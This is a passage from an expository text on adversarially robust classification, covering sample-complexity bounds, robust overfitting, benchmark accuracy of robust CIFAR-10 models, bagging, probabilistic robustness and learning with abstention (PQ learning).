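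If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.5, the classifier's robust risk is above 99.9%, because the classifier has put large weights on noise and the adversary can exploit all of them at once. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough to bring the robust risk below 1%. With a million coordinates and σ = 15.8, one example is still enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning by averaging takes about 60. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues implies that no other method can avoid this growth in the number of examples.

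The two theorems are compatible because one compares robust and ordinary learning on the hardest distributions, and the other compares them on a single, easy distribution. On the easy distribution, both tasks need far fewer examples than the worst-case bound of order p/ε, but the reduction is larger for ordinary learning.

Robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning even when a perfectly robust halfspace exists. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes distributions on which the ordinary error after m examples is of order 1/m, while every learner's robust risk is at least of order p/m. On these distributions, robust learning needs as much data as the worst-case theorem allows, about p times as much as ordinary learning. This gap disappears when the adversary's changes are much smaller than the distance between the classes.

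### Robust overfitting

Neural networks show a similar gap. In adversarial training, a network can keep improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images, which researchers call robust overfitting. Yang and colleagues found large differences between training and test accuracy for the three most robust training methods they examined. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference for two of them.

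*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) traces part of the problem to images that the network keeps getting wrong. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers stopped adversarial training partway and continued it with different sets of images. The network became more robust when they left out the hardest images, apparently because trying to fit those images had reduced its robustness.

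The 2026 theorem concerns a vote among many classifiers, so robust overfitting in a single network does not contradict it. A single classifier that makes no robust errors on its sample may still have a high robust risk, as the 2019 lower bound for proper learners shows. The theorem's bound is also uninformative at the sample sizes used to train these networks. A network with ten million weights can have a VC dimension of at least that order. For d = 10 million, the bound 60d/(m + 1) on the expected robust risk falls below 1 only when the sample size m is at least 600 million, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The classical bounds are just as uninformative for ordinary training, which still works very well.

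*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinary models. An adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 models | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 99.5% | not measured |
| Most robust model | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Average of 98 robust models | 87.49% | 53.44% |

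Even the most robust model fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Concentration of measure does not explain this failure rate, since the searches described earlier found error regions on CIFAR-10 that expand much too slowly to produce it. Some of the failures are probably on images that people would also mislabel.

The figure of 75.28% is also an upper limit, because it counts only the mistakes that a standard set of four attacks finds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) matched or beat that set on most models with other combinations of attacks. They also found that rankings depend heavily on the size of the allowed change. Under Euclidean distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places when that size varied. The attacks most similar to bit flips change a few coordinates by any amount, and existing benchmarks do not cover them. A network that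 withstands tiny changes to every pixel may be much weaker against such attacks.

### Has anyone tried bagging?

No published experiment appears to have tested the 2026 theorems' bagged algorithm on adversarially trained networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest future work on whether this kind of bagging would reduce robust overfitting.

The nearest test comes from network intrusion detection, where *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combined adversarial training with an ensemble of decision trees. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary models, 25% against adversarially trained ones and 3% against the combination. The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about the theorem, because the ensemble was based on LightGBM, which uses boosting, and the attacks were transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on a different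 model. An attacker who targeted the ensemble directly might do much better.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. The theorem needs on the order of d* runs of RERM, where d* is the dual VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* notes that d* equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for some neural networks. For a network with millions of weights, that could still mean millions of training runs, so any practical test would have to use far fewer and give up the guarantee. Adversarial training also needs adapting for yes/no features, because an attack cannot change a bit by a small amount. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues accumulate whole bit changes as training proceeds, using a method designed to make adversarial training faster.

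### Being right on most perturbations

One response to the negative results is to require a weaker form of robustness. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) studies probabilistic robustness, which lies between average-case and worst-case performance. In a version for bit strings, an input counts as an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction τ of the points in the ball around it.

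Under the uniform distribution, this is easy to achieve. If x is uniform and the flips are random, the altered string is uniform too, so the average share of wrong strings in a ball equals the ordinary error for any budget. By Markov's inequality, the share exceeds τ on at most a fraction (ordinary error)/τ of inputs. For τ = 1% and ε = 0.1, an ordinary error of 0.001 is enough. A learner of monotone conjunctions on 1,000 bits can reach that error with about 700,000 examples (δ = 0.1), and the guarantee covers any number of flips, whereas 108 million examples were too few for worst-case robustness against ten flips.

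For log-Lipschitz distributions, the ordinary error must be smaller by a further factor of up to α^ρ, which is polynomial in n when ρ is of order log n. Under arbitrary distributions, robust learning is still sometimes impossible. If every example is the all-0s string, the parity of all bits and the constant function 0 fit the data equally well but disagree when any single bit is flipped.

The guarantee suits random faults, such as transmission errors, but offers almost no protection against an attacker. A classifier could be wrong on 10^21 of the strings within ten flips of a 1,000-bit input and still satisfy the guarantee at τ = 1%. An attacker needs only one misclassified string, and for halfspaces, finding one is easy.

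### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain on inputs whose labels its training data do not determine. After the four examples in the elimination table, only two monotone conjunctions fit, x1 ∧ x3 and x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3, and they agree on 28 of the 32 strings. A classifier that labels those 28 and abstains on the other four never gives a wrong label. The attacker who turned 11100 into 10100 now gets an abstention instead of a false "harmless".

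Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser developed this idea in 2020 as PQ learning. The learner gets labelled examples from a distribution P and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from any source Q, including an attacker. It must make few mistakes on the batch while rarely abstaining on inputs from P.

1. Find a function h in the class that fits the training sample.
2. Look for another function that also fits the sample but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch, not counting inputs already rejected.
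3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, label the remaining inputs with h.

The target always fits the sample, so when the search ends, h can be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. There are at most 1/ε rounds, and each rejects few inputs from P, because two functions that fit a large sample rarely disagree there. It is enough to have

m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

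examples for a class H. For monotone conjunctions on 1,000 bits with ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 139,000. The bound holds for every distribution and any number of flips, even if the attacker has seen the training data. It does not contradict the earlier lower bounds, which apply to learners that must label every input.

In exchange, the learner may abstain on up to a tenth of ordinary inputs and on any number of altered ones. An app store could send these inputs to a human analyst, but a system that must act immediately may have no safe default. The learner also needs the test inputs in advance, and the search in step 2 can be slow for rich classes.

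The error limit covers the whole batch, which matters when attacks are rare. If 1% of apps are malicious, a classifier could mislabel all of them and still meet a limit of 10%. Lowering the limit, ε, to 0.001 would prevent that but require a sample of about 1.4 billion.
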